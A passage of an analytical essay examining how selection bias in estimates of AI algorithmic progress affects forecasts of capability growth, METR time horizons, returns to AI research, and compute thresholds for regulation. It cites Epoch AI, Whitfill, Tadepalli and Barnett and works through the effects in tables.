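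This range uses the same slopes as the family method, so the two are not independent. An s of −0.26 returns the 6-fold estimate. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI post is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. That interval is nearly as wide as this range, but it combines many sources of doubt in a single judgement. A table like this one lets readers replace the assumption about selection with their own.

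If the central estimate is otherwise sound, s would have to be about −0.41 for true progress to be only 3-fold a year. Models with ten times the typical compute for their date would then need to have algorithms about 2.6 times worse than average, or recorded compute that makes their algorithms look that much worse.

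## Which forecasts the bias changes

A wrong estimate of algorithmic progress can still give a correct forecast. The bias formula has a consequence that Whitfill's note does not spell out. The regression's slope is too large by a factor of 1 + s, and its estimate of effective compute growth, ĝ + δ, is too small by the same factor. Multiplying the two cancels the error:

β(1 + s)·(ĝ + δ) = β·(g + δ)

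The right-hand side is the true yearly fall in the average model's log loss. A forecaster who assumes compute will keep growing at the old rate therefore predicts average performance correctly, whatever the value of s. Forecasts for the largest models are correct only if the pattern of selection also continues, because the regression attributes any difference in large developers' algorithms to their compute.

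The forecasts are wrong when dataset growth changes from its past rate. In Whitfill's simulation, the true slope is 0.37, algorithms improve by 0.45 a year and datasets grow by about 0.95 a year. With a correlation of −0.5, s is about −0.255 and the regression estimates algorithmic progress at 0.93 a year. With a correlation of 0.5, s is about 0.255 and the estimate is 0.165. The table shows the yearly fall in log loss that each regression would predict.

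| Growth in datasets | True yearly fall in log loss | Predicted if s = −0.255 | Predicted if s = 0.255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 0.870 | 0.780 | 0.959 |
| Continues | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| Halves | 0.342 | 0.387 | 0.297 |
| Stops | 0.167 | 0.256 | 0.077 |

The prediction is wrong by β·s times the change in growth. The forecaster underestimates the harm from a slowdown if better algorithms go with less data, and overestimates it if they go with more. The forecast is less wrong than the estimate of progress behind it. With negative selection and no data growth, the estimate of progress is 2.1 times too high, but the flat slope offsets part of the error, so the forecast is 1.5 times too high.

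A similar error affects forecasts about a single developer that loses resources. In the simulated field, a tenfold cut in data would set a developer back by 1.6 years of the field's progress. The two regressions estimate 1.2 and 2.1 years. *How slower does takeoff go with 10× less compute*, a LessWrong post about a company in this position, points out that the company also benefits from new ideas more slowly, because a better algorithm improves a model only once the developer uses compute to train with it.

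The cancellation also requires the slope and the rate of progress to come from the same regression, so correcting only one of them can make a forecast worse. Suppose a forecaster takes the biased rate from published models but the correct slope of 0.37 from controlled experiments. Even if every trend continues, the predicted improvement is then 34% too fast with the negative s and 20% too slow with the positive s.

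### Slower compute growth

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models was still growing fivefold a year in November 2026. One reason to expect a slowdown is that larger investments take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but needs one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre. A new chip factory, which costs about $300 billion, takes four to five years.

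According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), continued fivefold annual growth would multiply the compute of the largest models by about 3,000 by 2030, while forecasts suggest that a 125-fold increase is possible without hitting hard limits on energy, chips or data. The smaller increase equals 2.6-fold growth a year over the same five years. The report adds that capability gains would depend more on algorithms if compute growth slowed, which is when the bias matters. An estimated efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year compounds to about 140-fold over five years. If s were −0.2 in the data behind that estimate, the true five-year gain would be about 13-fold, and if s were 0.2, it would be about 1,500-fold.

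Whitfill and colleagues avoid this problem in their forecast of the time horizon under slower compute growth. The time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of software task that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

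In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Let k be the rise in the log horizon per unit of log training compute when algorithms stay the same. The horizon then grows at the rate k·(g + δ). They also assume that the compute spent on experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. After a short adjustment, g is a fixed multiple, r, of the growth in experimental compute. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, then

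horizon growth = k·(1 + r)·δ

The forecast uses k and r only through the product k·(1 + r), which equals past horizon growth divided by past compute growth. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. A mistake in splitting past progress between compute and algorithms therefore does not change the forecast.

For past compute, the team used OpenAI's research and development spending from 2018 to 2025, taken from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into FLOP, the team had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how fully it used them. For future compute, the team used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after that. Under these assumptions, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would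 reach the same horizon seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

Avoiding the division requires assuming that algorithmic progress follows experimental compute. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, only the part of horizon growth that comes from training compute would slow. Tadepalli calculates from the team's figures that algorithms account for 46% of horizon growth (31% to 71%). In that case, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by 27% (15% to 35%) instead of 50%. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let research staff contribute to algorithms as well. Adding staff changes the result little, since horizon growth would still fall by about 45% if staff numbers kept growing while compute growth halved. Their model also excludes the possibility that AI researchers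 could accelerate progress without more compute.

Another appendix divides progress between compute and algorithms, so the choice of slope matters there. The team estimated the slope, k, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Because the small Llama models were trained for unusually long, the team replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. A single slope of 0.454 then explained 95% of the variation within the families, up from 91% before the adjustment. At this slope, ten times more compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer.

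The resulting estimate of algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. Using slopes within families removes the selection that affects a regression on all models, but two families provide little evidence. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a slope 20% flatter would raise the estimate to about 7-fold, and one 20% steeper would lower it to 2.2-fold. Neither change would affect the main forecast.

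The shape of the relationship affects that forecast more. The data level off somewhat at high compute, and when the team allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

### The returns to AI research

Models of self-accelerating AI research have to separate the contributions of algorithms and compute, because they are used to predict how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. The main quantity in these models is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A return of 1 means that doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency. Since the return is proportional to the logarithmic rate of progress, overstating that rate fourfold also overstates the return fourfold. The central estimates of the return that Tadepalli collects from other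 studies range from 0.8 to 4, so a fourfold error would be nearly as large as the whole range.

In Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, progress accelerates by itself only if this return is above 1 and AI takes over research tasks quickly enough. The second condition is comfortably met in the central case, but the return is only just above 1. The logarithm of efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and that of research staff by 0.86, so the return is 1.07. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. The fall in the cost of running models gets half the weight, and a sixth each goes to the rate from Ho and colleagues, the estimate for computer vision, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that does not depend on scale.

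Selection in the data of Ho and colleagues could change the answer even though the data has so little weight. If compute in their sample grew at 1.4 a year, an s of about −0.15 would bring Tadepalli's return down to 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, acceleration occurs in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, relies more heavily on Ho and colleagues. It assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The paper estimates that the actual increase is 9% or less, below that threshold, based on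 engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

The next table applies the bias formula to both models. It corrects only the estimate from Ho and colleagues and again assumes compute growth of 1.4.

| Selection coefficient s | True efficiency gain per year if the estimate is 3-fold | Productivity gain needed per index point | Return in Tadepalli's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.4-fold | 48% | 0.93 |
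| −0.2 | 1.8-fold | 28% | 0.97 |
| 0 | 3-fold | 15% | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 4.9-fold | 11% | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 6.3-fold | 9% | 1.21 |

The September paper's conclusion would change if efficiency grew about 7-fold or more a year. The paper lists 10-fold as an alternative estimate, and at that rate the required gain would be about 7%, less than the estimated 9%. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the 10-fold figure describes recent progress, and research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

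The calculation also depends on how much capability rises with compute. The paper takes this slope, 6.5 index points per unit of natural log compute, from a regression across models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a similar regression without release dates gave a slope about 31% steeper than the one from model families. Correcting the slope by that much would raise the required gain from 15% to 20%. If the slope and the rate of progress came from the same regression, their errors would partly cancel, as in the simulated example. Here they come from different data sets, so there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

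Neither paper cites Whitfill's note, although Whitfill co-authored the September one. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth, 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, is wide enough to cover the effect of moderate selection, but it is centred on the uncorrected average, and its width comes from the sources' confidence intervals, which do not account for selection. The September paper calls for companies to disclose the training compute of models released since 2024. This would reduce errors in recorded compute but would not remove selection bias, because developers would still have chosen the scale of each model.

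The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also bases its predictions on effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original model used time horizons to set the effective compute required for this. As long as compute growth continues, such a model can give the right date even if it wrongly divides past progress between compute and algorithms, provided that its estimates are consistent with each other. The division matters once compute growth changes or AI begins to speed up algorithmic research.

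### Compute thresholds in regulation

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. It considers a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and monitor large clusters of AI chips. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model takes less compute to train, so governments must keep lowering the threshold. Eventually a small, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train one.

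How soon this happens depends on the rate of progress, for which Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. It also includes 1.7-fold, the rate that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies if s is −0.2. About a hundred H100 chips could do a run of 10^23 FLOP in a month.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years | Years until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
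|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 13 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 10^23 FLOP | 3 |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.7 |

Barnett argues that governments would probably have to restrict AI research as well to hold back progress for more than a few months. At 60-fold a year, efficiency would improve almost eightfold in six months, which supports this view. At 3-fold a year, it would improve only 1.7-fold in that time, and governments would have longer to act.

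A compute threshold has to stop the most efficient developer, so an estimate based on the model trained with the least compute at each capability level may suit a regulator better than an estimate of average progress. Errors in recorded compute would still mislead the regulator, and so could distillation. Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter post that distillation lets a developer match an existing larger model with less compute, but does not let someone limited to 10^25 FLOP surpass what that much compute could already achieve. Nobody could distil a dangerous model if governments had prevented it from being trained.

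A cap on training compute would also end the growth in compute that accompanied past progress. Gains that depend on scale would then contribute less, so progress would probably be slower than the historical estimate. Relying on this slowdown would be risky, however, because a regulator who underestimates progress may allow a dangerous model, while overestimating it sets the threshold too low and blocks some harmless ones. Barnett similarly recommends a conservative approach because governments may not know when they are about to lose control.

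Other forecasts about thresholds don't depend on algorithms. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts follow from trends in compute, so selection bias doesn't affect them, though it does affect forecasts of how capable a model just below the threshold would be.

### Whether the estimates support one another

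The upper part of Barnett's range is far above the estimate of Ho and colleagues, and Ho now favours a higher figure than that estimate. In a February 2026 post, he accepts Whitfill's objection to the original paper but gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This guess covers all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason, while the original estimate covered only initial training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists the organisation's work on the subject up to September 2026 and includes no newer estimate of the overall rate.

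Ho still believes that efficiency improves several-fold a year. One reason is that studies using different approaches all find such rates possible, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. He also considers the rate consistent with results for computer vision and figures from AI companies, and cites the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. He does not claim much precision and says his guess might be different on another day.

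Agreement between studies is good evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose that half of the variance in each study's error comes from a source that all the studies share. Four such studies are then only as informative as 1.6 independent ones, and any number of them would be less informative than two independent ones. A shared bias can also make agreement misleading, since the studies would agree even if they were all wrong by the same factor.

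Three of the studies on Ho's list have Ho as an author, and several rely on Epoch AI's compute figures, so an error in those figures would affect several results in the same direction. The 6-fold and 3.5-fold estimates use slopes from model families, which avoids the selection problem that Whitfill described, but both rely on Llama 3.1. Anthropic's 3-fold figure for later training stages adds little, because the company calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning.

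Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they tend to err in opposite directions. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, two such methods both found rapid progress. The regression without release dates, which tends to underestimate progress, gave 2.7-fold, and following the models that used the least compute, which tends to overestimate it, gave about 10-fold. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b is also informative because a lasting difference between developers cannot explain its result.

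This evidence supports several-fold progress better than it supports 10-fold. The 10-fold figure depends partly on gains from later training stages. Ho's post lists a gain of roughly 10-fold from early reasoning models on some tests. Spread over two years and combined with 3-fold annual progress in initial training, that would give about 9.5-fold a year, but only for those two years. Ho is also uneasy that 10-fold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. He suggests that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the difference, but he is not convinced that they fully account for it.

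Ho expects a higher rate of progress to raise estimates of the return to research several-fold. But the return depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain, so raising that gain from 3-fold to 10-fold multiplies the return by only 2.1. That would still lift most published estimates above 1. Yet Ho considers self-sustaining acceleration less likely than he did before, because if much of past progress came from using a few algorithms at larger scale, progress would slow once compute stopped growing.
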